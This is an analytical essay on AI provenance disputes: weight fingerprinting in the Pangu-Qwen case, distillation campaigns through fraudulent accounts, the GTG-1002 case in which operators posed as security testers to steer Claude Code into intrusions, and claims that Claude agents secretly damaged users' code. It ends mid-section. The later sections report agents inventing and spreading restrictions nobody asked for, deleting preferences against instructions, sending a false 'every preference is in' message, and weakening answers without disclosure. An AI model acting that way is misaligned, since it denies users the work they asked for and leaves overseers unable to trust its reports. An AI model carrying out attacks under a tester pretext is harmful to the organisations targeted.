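Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion weights and is a "mixture of experts", which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each piece of text. Qwen-2.5 14B has about 14 billion weights and uses all of them every time. A developer can copy a small model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and continue the training, a process called upcycling. HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had upcycled Qwen-2.5 14B to make Pangu while telling the public that it had trained Pangu from scratch.

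Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out HonestAGI's evidence. They compared the models' attention matrices, the tables of weights that control how much each word in a text draws on other words. Every layer of the model has four: query, key, value and output. The method works as follows:

1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of the weights in the query matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. In Qwen-2.5 14B, this reduces about 26 million weights to one number.
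2. List these numbers from the first layer to the last. Qwen-2.5 14B has 48 layers, so its list has 48 numbers. If the other model has a different number of layers, stretch the shorter list to match.
3. Rescale each list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiply the two models' numbers layer by layer and average the products, which gives the correlation.
4. Repeat this for the key, value and output matrices, and average the four correlations.

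For rescaled lists *a* and *b* with *L* layers, the correlation is:

***r* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*_L*b*_L) / *L***

A correlation of 1 means that the lists have exactly the same shape, even if the original numbers differ. For example, standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in one model correlate perfectly with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 in another.

Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B scored 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models, including other Qwen models and Meta's Llama. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

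They also looked at models whose ancestry is public. The curves for Llama-3.1 70B barely changed after Nvidia trained it further. A mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from Qwen-1.8B, the closest parallel to what Huawei allegedly did, also still strongly resembled its parent.

### Huawei's denial and the objections

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, a day after the paper appeared, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The Decoder reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend hardware. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards.

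This acknowledgement matters because some of HonestAGI's evidence concerned code. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that HonestAGI found a notice in Huawei's files reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is strong evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, which Huawei doesn't dispute, but weak evidence that it copied the weights, because a developer can reuse the code that defines a model's structure and still train new weights from scratch.

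After HonestAGI's page disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site, the user sweetsky123 re-uploaded it in *LLM-Fingerprint*. This copy adds that Pangu's attention layers contain bias terms (small added constants), as Qwen's did up to version 2.5. Most open models released recently don't have them. Reused code would also explain why Pangu has bias terms, but not why their spread varies from layer to layer in nearly the same way as Qwen's.

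Pangu's developers also objected to the method. In a reply on GitHub that the Chinese press reported at the time, they said they had applied it to Baichuan2-13B, another Chinese company's model, and reported scores of 0.86 against Qwen-2.5 14B and 0.84 against Pangu. If those figures are right, a score above 0.8 is less remarkable than HonestAGI suggested, though the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen is still higher.

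Some unrelated models can be expected to get high scores for statistical reasons. If the spread of the weights rises fairly steadily from the first layer to the last in two models, their lists will correlate strongly even if the models share no weights. Comparing many models also makes a false match more likely. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a test that wrongly matched only 1% of unrelated pairs could easily produce one false match.

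In HonestAGI's analysis, Yoon and colleagues also wrote that Pangu's core contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct", but comparing weights cannot establish what an engineer knew. Copying would not necessarily have been theft either, because Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that lets others build on it if they keep the required notices. The more serious charge is therefore that Huawei lied about how it made Pangu.

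### Later tests of the method

Other researchers have since tested HonestAGI's method, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran the method, which they call PDF, on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 99.2% of related ones, a likelihood ratio of about 99. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that a method labelled PDF gave high scores even to models with independent origins.

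Both results could be right. A method that gives related pairs 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.90 can do very well on a benchmark, because the researcher can set the threshold between those scores. With such a method, a score of 0.927 would suggest that the models are unrelated. In *Who Built This Model?*, pairs of Qwen models that shared a parent or differed only by further training scored at least 0.997. Pangu's lower score might mean that the two models are unrelated, or it might reflect much heavier retraining, since Huawei said it had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

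Suppose that 5% of companies claiming to have trained a model like this from scratch actually copied one (an invented figure). A likelihood ratio of 99 would raise the probability of copying to 84%. If 90% of upcycled models and 30% of unrelated ones would score 0.927 or more, the ratio is only 3 and the probability is 14%. The result therefore depends mainly on how often unrelated models *with a similar structure* score this high, and HonestAGI's 12 models were too few to establish that.

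Newer methods use far more of the information in the weights. Zhang and Goldstein compare two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. They look for a rotation or reordering that lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, then calculate how likely such a close fit would be if the models had started from separate random weights. To check that the method detects shared weights rather than shared training data, they trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models matched when they had the same starting point, but not when they shared only the training data.

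Pangu and Qwen break text into different tokens, which could interfere with this comparison. Zhang and Goldstein also tested this problem. They gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the method found no significant match. After 3.3 billion, the probability of so good a match by chance was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Zeng et al. (2026) report in *AWM* that another weight-based method made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models.

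Zhang and Goldstein describe Pangu Pro MoE's origin as unclear, and no court or neutral panel appears to have ruled on it. Developers normally save copies of a model throughout its training, and Huawei's would be better evidence than any comparison of the finished models. If the earliest copies are close to random and later ones gradually improve, Huawei trained the model from scratch. It didn't if the first copy already resembles Qwen. Huawei could let an outside expert examine the copies without publishing them.

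### The anonymous letter

Within days of HonestAGI's paper, someone claiming to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab posted a long letter on GitHub. FeedBagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models* quotes the letter's opening and summarises its main allegation, that another team at Huawei had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models and presented them as original work.

The author listed details about the lab and its managers as proof of identity. Former colleagues could check these, but correct details would show only that the author knew the lab, just as Curveball's knowledge of a site showed only that he had been there. A former employee or a well-informed rival might know the same things. The author also accused another team, so some of the account may be second-hand, and the author may have resented that team's success.

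The details that would have left records are more useful. According to translations of the letter, the author alleged that an earlier Pangu model with 135 billion weights came from Qwen 1.5 110B and that its code still used the name Qwen. Huawei could check this in its archives, but outsiders would need the weights or the code.

The letter's author could have read HonestAGI's paper first, so the letter's claim about Pangu Pro MoE adds little independent evidence to the weight comparison. Its claims about other models couldn't have come from the paper's measurements. HonestAGI also reported that several people who said they were on the Pangu team had confirmed the accusation in private messages, but acknowledged that it couldn't verify who they were. One of them may have been the letter's author, so it would be a mistake to count each message as a new source.

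Pangu's vocabulary differs from Qwen's, which is mild evidence against copying. Anonymous posters claiming to be insiders said the team had changed the vocabulary, and HonestAGI used their claim to explain the difference, suggesting that the change was meant to hide the copying. That is possible, but analysts explained away the wall that contradicted Curveball's story in much the same way.

Some of the press coverage also came from a newspaper whose owner had a stake in the dispute. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. This doesn't make the report wrong, but it is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

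### The distillation accusations

In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This requires no access to the original model's weights. The technique is common and legitimate, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic object to rivals using it on their models in breach of their terms of service.

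On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. Reuters quoted the memo in a report carried by The News. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including using third-party routers to hide where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. The quoted passages don't include the number of accounts or requests. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

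Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's stated grounds for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
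| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. That is a small amount of data, but not useless. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its R1 model into several smaller ones.

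Anthropic is well placed to know that people used false accounts, because it runs the service. It says it has "high confidence" about which company was behind each campaign, based partly on reports from other companies that saw the same activity. But it can't see what happened to the answers after they left its servers, and a rival might use Claude for purposes other than training, such as writing software or testing how its own model compares. Repeated requests for step-by-step reasoning are more suspicious, because that reasoning is so useful for training. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. That would also be suspicious, although a company running comparison tests would be keen to try a new model too.

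Resellers make it harder to tell who is behind an account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so customers there use resellers. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. An investigator who finds one suspicious account in such a network can't assume that the others served the same customer.

None of the three developers appears to have published a detailed reply to Anthropic's figures. This is weak evidence, since a company might not reply whether the figures were right or wrong. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-generated text.

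The US government has taken the companies' side. ASIS International reports that a 2026 memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns. The memo is an official accusation, not a published investigation, and if it relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government, it doesn't corroborate their claims. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Mahmood, a policy analyst at the America First Policy Institute, stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He also noted that Google and xAI had made accusations against Chinese companies. If several companies found the same thing in their own logs, their findings would corroborate each other, unless they all relied on a shared list of suspect addresses.

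The accusers' interests also matter. Anthropic argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Press accounts also changed the allegation. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the developers of violating "corporate law", but the company had alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

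Anthropic's evidence justifies closing the accounts, which requires only fairly modest evidence because a wrongly banned customer can appeal. Outsiders would need stronger evidence to conclude that any particular model got its abilities from Claude.

### Models that call themselves by another name

A model's mistaken claim about its identity doesn't prove distillation, though people often treat it as proof. In December 2024, for example, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers could cause this, but so could training on ordinary web pages, which include huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations that people have posted. Whoever runs the service can also give a model any name through a hidden instruction.

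Suppose 40% of models distilled from ChatGPT would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so would 20% of models trained on the open web. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so seeing a model do this would only double the odds that it was distilled. A careful distiller would delete the name from the training data, so a model that never uses it may still have been distilled.

Other similarities between models' answers have the same problem. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) warns that unrelated models can agree by chance because they learned from overlapping text. It recommends measuring how often models known to be unrelated agree before drawing conclusions about a suspected copy. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

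Rare knowledge is better evidence of copying. In 2024, MiniCPM's developers in China found that Llama3-V, a model from a team that included Stanford students, could read the same ancient Chinese inscriptions as MiniCPM. Few models could have learned this skill by accident. Llama3-V's developers withdrew the model and apologised. A developer who suspects copying should therefore look for an unusual ability or error that no public source would teach.

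### GTG-1002 and evidence that only the accuser holds

Claims of covert misuse often depend even more on the accuser's records. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. It said it had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities.

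Anthropic says the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. By its account, Claude then searched networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Security specialists complained that they had no way to check this. CyberScoop reports the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as internet addresses, file names and malware signatures that other organisations can search for in their own systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it linked the group to the Chinese state, and that no government had publicly confirmed the link at the time. A Chinese Foreign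 Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details. Publishing its detection methods would help future attackers, and the victims may have wanted privacy. The group mostly used common open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to list. But Anthropic could probably have published some internet addresses or attack times without much harm, and at least a general explanation of why it blamed a state.

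The complaint affects some parts of the report more than others. Anthropic's own logs are direct evidence of what users asked Claude to do. They are weaker evidence of what happened to the victims, because Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work. Only the victims' records could establish whether an intrusion succeeded. The 80–90% figure depends on how Anthropic defined and counted tactical work, which it didn't explain. Anthropic also cited a pace of several operations per second as proof of autonomy. That pace rules out a person typing each command, but a conventional script can work just as fast.

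The claim about the Chinese state is the hardest to assess. Anthropic published no grounds for it, so outsiders can rely only on the company's competence and honesty. Anthropic had some incentive to exaggerate the attackers' sophistication, because this would make its product look powerful and its failure to stop them sooner look more excusable. But admitting that spies had misused Claude was embarrassing, and if the company had invented the attack, the authorities and victims it said it had notified could have exposed it. It is reasonable to believe that somebody misused Claude roughly as described, and to treat the attribution to a state as possible but unconfirmed.

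An organisation that fears it was a target can search its logs for the kinds of activity Anthropic described and change any exposed passwords without knowing who the attackers were.

### What outsiders can test

The evidence available to outsiders depends mainly on what the accused developer has released.

| Available to outsiders | What they can test | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | Whether one model's weights came from the other's | Some methods match unrelated models; weights don't show who copied them or why |
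| Outputs only | Whether two services probably run the same model; whether a model learned from specially marked text | Chance agreement, random variation and hidden instructions; marking has to begin before the copying |
| Neither weights nor relevant outputs | Whether the accuser's account is consistent and fits records held by others | Outsiders depend on the accuser's choice of evidence |

Comparing weights is almost useless for detecting distillation, because the student model has its own weights. Pangu could pass Zhang and Goldstein's test even if Huawei had trained it on Qwen's answers. Weight comparisons also don't show which of two related models came first. In the Pangu case, the release dates show that Qwen-2.5 did, since Alibaba published it in 2024.

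Tests that use only a model's outputs can require surprisingly few resources. Bruckner (2026, *One Token Is Enough*) repeatedly asked models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, in four languages. Each model gives certain answers more often than others, so the pattern works as a fingerprint. Bruckner found one service, sold under a company's own brand as its flagship model, whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. Such a match is good evidence about which model a service runs, but it doesn't show what a different model was trained on. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) warns that output-based methods are sensitive to randomness and deliberate rewording.

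To detect distillation from outputs, a developer can mark its model's text in advance by slightly favouring some words over others in a secret pattern. A model trained on enough of that text picks up the pattern. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tested a version that targets what a model trained on the text is likely to learn. This version was better than an older marking method at distinguishing models trained on marked text from other models. It also puts an upper limit on the false positive rate, which matters to anyone accused of copying. But marking can make the original model less accurate, and it can't provide evidence about text collected before marking began. These tests detect copying, so an investigator who suspects a hidden loyalty needs to test the model's behaviour instead.

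### Letting a third party read private logs

A company's logs contain customers' conversations and details of how it catches intruders, so it can rarely publish them. A trusted outsider could read them on the company's premises and publish only the conclusions. This is plausible because METR read OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face attack.

The accuser should first preserve all the relevant logs and give the reviewer a digital fingerprint of them. The reviewer should then choose which accounts to examine, because the accuser would pick the ones that best support its case.

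The reviewer's most valuable measurement is how often the company's attribution rule wrongly links an account to a rival. Suppose a company has 100,000 accounts, and its rule links 500 of them to a rival. The reviewer applies the same rule to 10,000 accounts known to have no connection to the rival, and it wrongly flags 20. At that rate, the rule would wrongly flag about 200 of the company's accounts, so roughly 40% of the 500 may be innocent. The accusation might still be right, but the company shouldn't describe all 500 accounts as the rival's.

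For distillation, the reviewer also needs evidence from the accused. Both companies could use the same secret key to convert their text into short codes, so neither would have to show the other its text. The reviewer could then look for matches between the accuser's outputs and the accused's training data. A long answer that appears word for word in both would be strong evidence, unless it is also on the public web. Rewritten answers wouldn't match, and the accused could leave out incriminating files, so a lack of matches would not clear the accused. A developer that wanted to clear its name could let the reviewer take the data directly from its training servers.

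For GTG-1002, the reviewer could compare the times of Claude's commands with the victims' server logs. Matching entries would confirm the intrusions using records that Anthropic didn't create. The reviewer could also ask the victims whether they had hired anyone to test their security, because the operators had told Claude that they were doing such work.

The reviewer should be free to publish unwelcome findings, and its fee shouldn't depend on the result. The reviewer could report the number of accounts examined, the error rate and its confidence in each claim without naming customers or revealing detection methods. It would still struggle to determine whether the operators worked for the Chinese state. That would probably take an intelligence agency with its own sources.

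## The accusation that Claude secretly sabotages its users' work

In late November 2026, several developers said that Anthropic's Claude models had secretly damaged their software. Anthropic, which had been the accuser in the distillation dispute, denies training Claude to do this. It acknowledges, though, that for two days in June it weakened one model's help with some AI research without telling the users affected. The developers have more evidence than most people who report harmful behavior by a model, because a coding agent (a model that writes and runs code with little supervision) leaves behind the code, a history of changes and often a log of the session.

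The accusers suspect two motives. Some think Claude damages AI research to protect Anthropic from competitors, which would be a hidden loyalty to Anthropic. Others think it imposes moral or political views on products it helps build. A dating app doesn't compete with Anthropic, so evidence that Claude tampered with one barely supports the claim about competition.

### What the users published

On 24 November Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, posted on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, explains that he meant machine learning research and notes that his LinkedIn profile lists past contract work for Anthropic. Schirano built a tool called DoNotSabotage that sends work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon instead of Claude. The post had nearly 3 million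 views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026), but he doesn't appear to have published any code or logs with it.

Three days later a developer known as Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, published a comparison. A model he had built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps (adjustments to the model's weights, each based on a batch of examples), while one he had built with Neon produced clean images after 4,000. According to a ZeroHedge article reposted by Freedom Bunker, he explained that Claude had built something different from what it told him, ignored explicit instructions, slowed his training runs and given the model too few high-resolution examples. After Neon audited his other projects, he said that removing Claude's changes made inference (running a finished model) 1.6 times faster.

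Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the AI matchmaking company Keeper, published the most detailed evidence. He said Neon had found that Claude added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ. Mint reports that his evidence includes a commit (a recorded change to the code) that lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, and a test in which the code discards a sample member's request for light skin and blue eyes. He has not released the logs for the IQ model.

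He also posted a timeline. A Keeper engineer had assembled it from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the code history, and Neon had summarised it.

| Date | Keeper's account |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer tells Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone |
| 20 October | Keeper's machine learning lead says to keep every preference unless it hurts accuracy, and Claude agrees. Within two hours one helper agent shelves ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another adds skin tone |
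| 22 October | A shortened update for leadership omits skin tone. Claude tells the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences will stay. Hours later a review agent says a person should decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them |
| 19 November | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is in. Eleven minutes later it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable preferences about looks |
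| 20 November | Another agent applies the rule that "skin tone is protected" to a new task |

Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, other traits such as eye colour disappeared too, because the code threw out a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. Nobody outside Keeper appears to have checked these figures.

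Other developers then described similar problems. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law and broken ad tracking for 60% of his test players. Another developer, Wappy, asked Neon to audit 40 days of Claude's work, and Neon classed 142 of 413 commits as "security theater".

### What Anthropic denies and what it admits

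Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, told Schirano on 25 November that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when customers use the model. Two days later he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese account, adds that Arbus said Anthropic had seen this in its internal work too.

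These denials don't rule out sabotage. Claude could damage work without Anthropic having trained it to, and Arbus said only that *some* reports looked like overcaution, without giving figures. But he was specific enough that a leaked document or a former employee could prove him wrong, and false public statements can be expensive for a company that sells shares. The denials therefore deserve a little more weight than vague ones would.

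Anthropic's documents from June are the best evidence that it would ever secretly sabotage its users' work. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card described safeguards against "frontier LLM development", which Freedom Bunker lists as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. When Anthropic's systems flagged a request, they could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it answered, or slightly modify its weights. Anthropic wrote in the card that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

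Fortune (2026) pointed out that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, whereas Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology came with a notice. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to a later Fortune (2026) article, one of Anthropic's reasons for the limits was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own AI chips.

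Researchers were furious, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Flagged requests now go to another model with a visible notice. Anthropic's technical documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category and warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it.

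Anthropic has thus admitted to something close to what Schirano alleges, but it lasted two days, happened more than five months earlier, and was disclosed in a document that Anthropic published at the time. Some posts in November cited the June card as if it still applied. This was an easy mistake to make because Anthropic had left the original card on its website alongside the revised version, with no log of the changes.

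Fable 5.2 has different limits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the model's release date as 9 November. Arbus said the company had limited some of the model's AI research skills during training, such as writing kernels (low-level code that runs on AI chips), which left it about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian article based on TechCrunch's report, says Anthropic claims in the model's documentation that the limits do not affect ordinary programming.

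Some outside evidence supports the existence of these limits. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes a statement that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the released model. He thinks Anthropic may have weakened the released model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. That motive is a guess, and the day after the release Anthropic said it had already met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

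### What the Keeper evidence establishes

Kozloski alleges three things: that Claude changed Keeper's code against instructions, that it did so deliberately and hid it, and that Anthropic wanted it to.

The evidence for the first is good if the exhibits are genuine. Anyone who can read code can see whether it discards a preference, whatever Neon called it. The co-author line shows that Claude was involved in the commit but not which lines it wrote, so an investigator would also want the session logs. Kozloski has offered to show his screen live to independent researchers, but a complete copy of the logs would let them choose what to read.

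The evidence of concealment is mixed. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, objected to the word "silently". On 22 October Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary sent with the code for review mentioned the change in one line. A model trying to hide the change would be unlikely to write either. Kozloski replied that Keeper ships about a million lines of code a week, that only an automated bot had read these, and that nobody had asked for the rule. The complaint about the rule is fair, but the reply also means that nobody at Keeper was reading what Claude disclosed.

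The draft message of 19 November looks worse for Claude, because it was false. Kozloski says Claude knew it was false. But in his own timeline, Claude noted the missing preferences eleven minutes after the draft, so in the session where it wrote the message, it may not have known about a deletion another agent had made four weeks earlier. The full logs should show what information Claude had in that session and whether it corrected the message afterwards.

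Other critics cited a line that read "unless you say yes" as evidence that Claude had asked for permission and Keeper's staff had ignored the request. Kozloski says the line concerned a different question, and that Claude's stated default for members' written preferences was to keep them. Checking the full logs could settle this dispute too.

The rule also discarded preferences that mentioned features Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles. This is much easier to explain as a clumsy filter than as ideology. Claude might still have added the filter for a moral reason and written it badly.

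Kozloski has published almost nothing that supports the third claim. Claude presumably learned from its training to treat ethnicity as sensitive, since many laws forbid ethnic discrimination, and Anthropic may have reinforced this. The company would then bear some responsibility for the result, even though it hadn't wanted Claude to override a customer. Evidence that Anthropic directed this would be something like an internal instruction, training examples that rewarded hidden changes, or a safeguard that acted on requests like Keeper's. In June there was evidence of this kind, which Anthropic itself had published.

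### How well the explanations fit

**Undisclosed limits** should be taken seriously as an explanation because Anthropic has used them before. But the June limits applied to Fable 5 and to the development of large language models, while Keeper's commit names Opus 5.5 and concerns a dating app. For hidden limits to explain Keeper's case, Anthropic would have to have extended them to another model and an unrelated subject, then lied about it.

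A quiet change can also have an ordinary explanation. In April 2026 users complained that Claude had become worse, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving money or computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company had adjusted how much reasoning its Claude Code tool did by default, but denied that saving money or computing power was the reason. The users were right that something had changed, though some of their evidence was poor. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* describes a widely shared benchmark comparison in which Claude's score fell from 83.3% to 68.3%. The two runs had used different sets of tasks, and an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, said that performance on comparable tasks had changed only modestly.

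**Disclosed limits.** Claude made Keeper's rule on 20 October, almost three weeks before Fable 5.2's release, so that model's limits can't be the origin of the rule. The limits might explain slow training or inference code that someone later produced with Fable 5.2. A limit on skill makes a model's work worse, but it doesn't make the model delete something it has agreed to keep.

**Rules the model made for itself** fit Keeper's timeline best. One agent invented a restriction, another widened it and a third carried it into new work. Wappy's audit describes something similar, in which later Claude sessions treated limits on the length of inputs and outputs as fixed. But "overcaution" doesn't adequately describe telling a manager that every preference is in when it isn't. That needs a second explanation, such as one agent not knowing what another had done.

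Coding agents from several companies often make the ordinary error of doing things nobody asked for. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* summarises *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs. Claude Code and the equivalent tools from OpenAI and Google exceeded their instructions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. In another study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs on vague requests broke at least one limit the researchers had set. Real work may differ from these tests, but at a rate of 5.4%, a project with 200 tasks would contain about 11 cases of overreach.

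Giving up early can also look like sabotage. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The figure would help explain a stalled research project, but it doesn't show why the model quit or whether other companies' models quit as often.

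**Trained sabotage** would explain every complaint, but so would less surprising causes. Claude's disclosures to Keeper's engineer count against the sabotage explanation, as does the variety of the alleged victims, since Anthropic would gain nothing from breaking a mobile game's ad tracking. If Anthropic had trained Claude to hinder competitors, the damage should be concentrated in AI research. The published cases can't show whether it is, because people choose what to post and nobody has counted the research projects on which Claude worked normally.

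Astropulse's comparison is the main published evidence about AI research, and it is compatible with nearly all of these explanations. Arbus said it wasn't a side-by-side test, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon had Claude's code to build on, and Astropulse already knew what had gone wrong. Step counts can also mislead, because batches can differ in size. In a hypothetical case, 24,000 steps with 64 images each use about 1.5 million images, while 4,000 steps with 512 each use about 2 million. Astropulse's actual batch sizes may have been equal. Arbus asked Astropulse for the session IDs, and on 28 November Astropulse said he was "collecting a packet".

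### Apologies and leading audits

Several users treated Claude's words as a confession. Schirano said that Claude admits "it was a mistake" when challenged. When another user pressed Claude about Keeper, Claude replied, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop". Claude wrote this in a session that had played no part in Keeper's work, and added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive.

Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, argued that such replies prove nothing, because chatbots almost always apologise, even when their original choice was right. Suppose a model would apologise 95% of the time if it had sabotaged the work and 90% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an apology would raise a 10% probability of sabotage to about 10.5%. A model also has no reliable way to recall how its developer trained it or why it did something in an earlier session. It generates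 an explanation from the text in its context, which by then includes an angry accusation.

Breunig's argument applies to Claude's confessions but not to the commit or the Slack messages. It also implies that a denial from Claude is no better as evidence than an apology. An apology can still contain a useful lead, such as the name of the file containing the fault, which the user can then open. A user who follows Arbus's advice to ask Claude to review and remove its own rules should likewise check the files to confirm that the rules are gone.

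Breunig also said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI, citing its limits on Fable 5.2. Customers may reasonably dislike paying for a model with some skills reduced, but June's hidden limits are a better reason for distrust than limits the company has acknowledged. Distrust is a reason to ask Anthropic for records rather than accept its word, but it isn't evidence about what happened to Keeper's code.

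The audit instructions also suggested what to find. Kozloski described his as an audit "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models", and later said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Wappy asked Neon to find where Opus had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Both users named a suspect, and Wappy assumed the offence. Developers train models to be helpful, and a list of findings looks like the most helpful answer. Any large body of code contains odd decisions, so the auditor will find something to list and can describe it in the terms the user supplied.

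Google makes Neon and competes with Anthropic, which is another reason for caution, though nobody has produced evidence that Google trained Neon to disparage Claude. A user can address both worries by repeating the audit with a different company's model and neutral instructions. Auditing everybody's work also helps. Al Toukhi's audit listed 58 unwanted policies in his game, but only about 40 came from AI agents, and the rest came from his teammates or unfinished default settings.

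Neon's audit was badly worded, but it led Keeper to a real fault in code that discards members' preferences. That finding does not depend on Neon's account. The word "intentionally" is Neon's interpretation, at least until Kozloski publishes the logs for the IQ model.

### A blinded test of the code

Guillaume Verdon, a technologist who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for third-party audits showing that Claude doesn't sabotage machine learning research. A fair one would hide who wrote each piece of code. It could work as follows:

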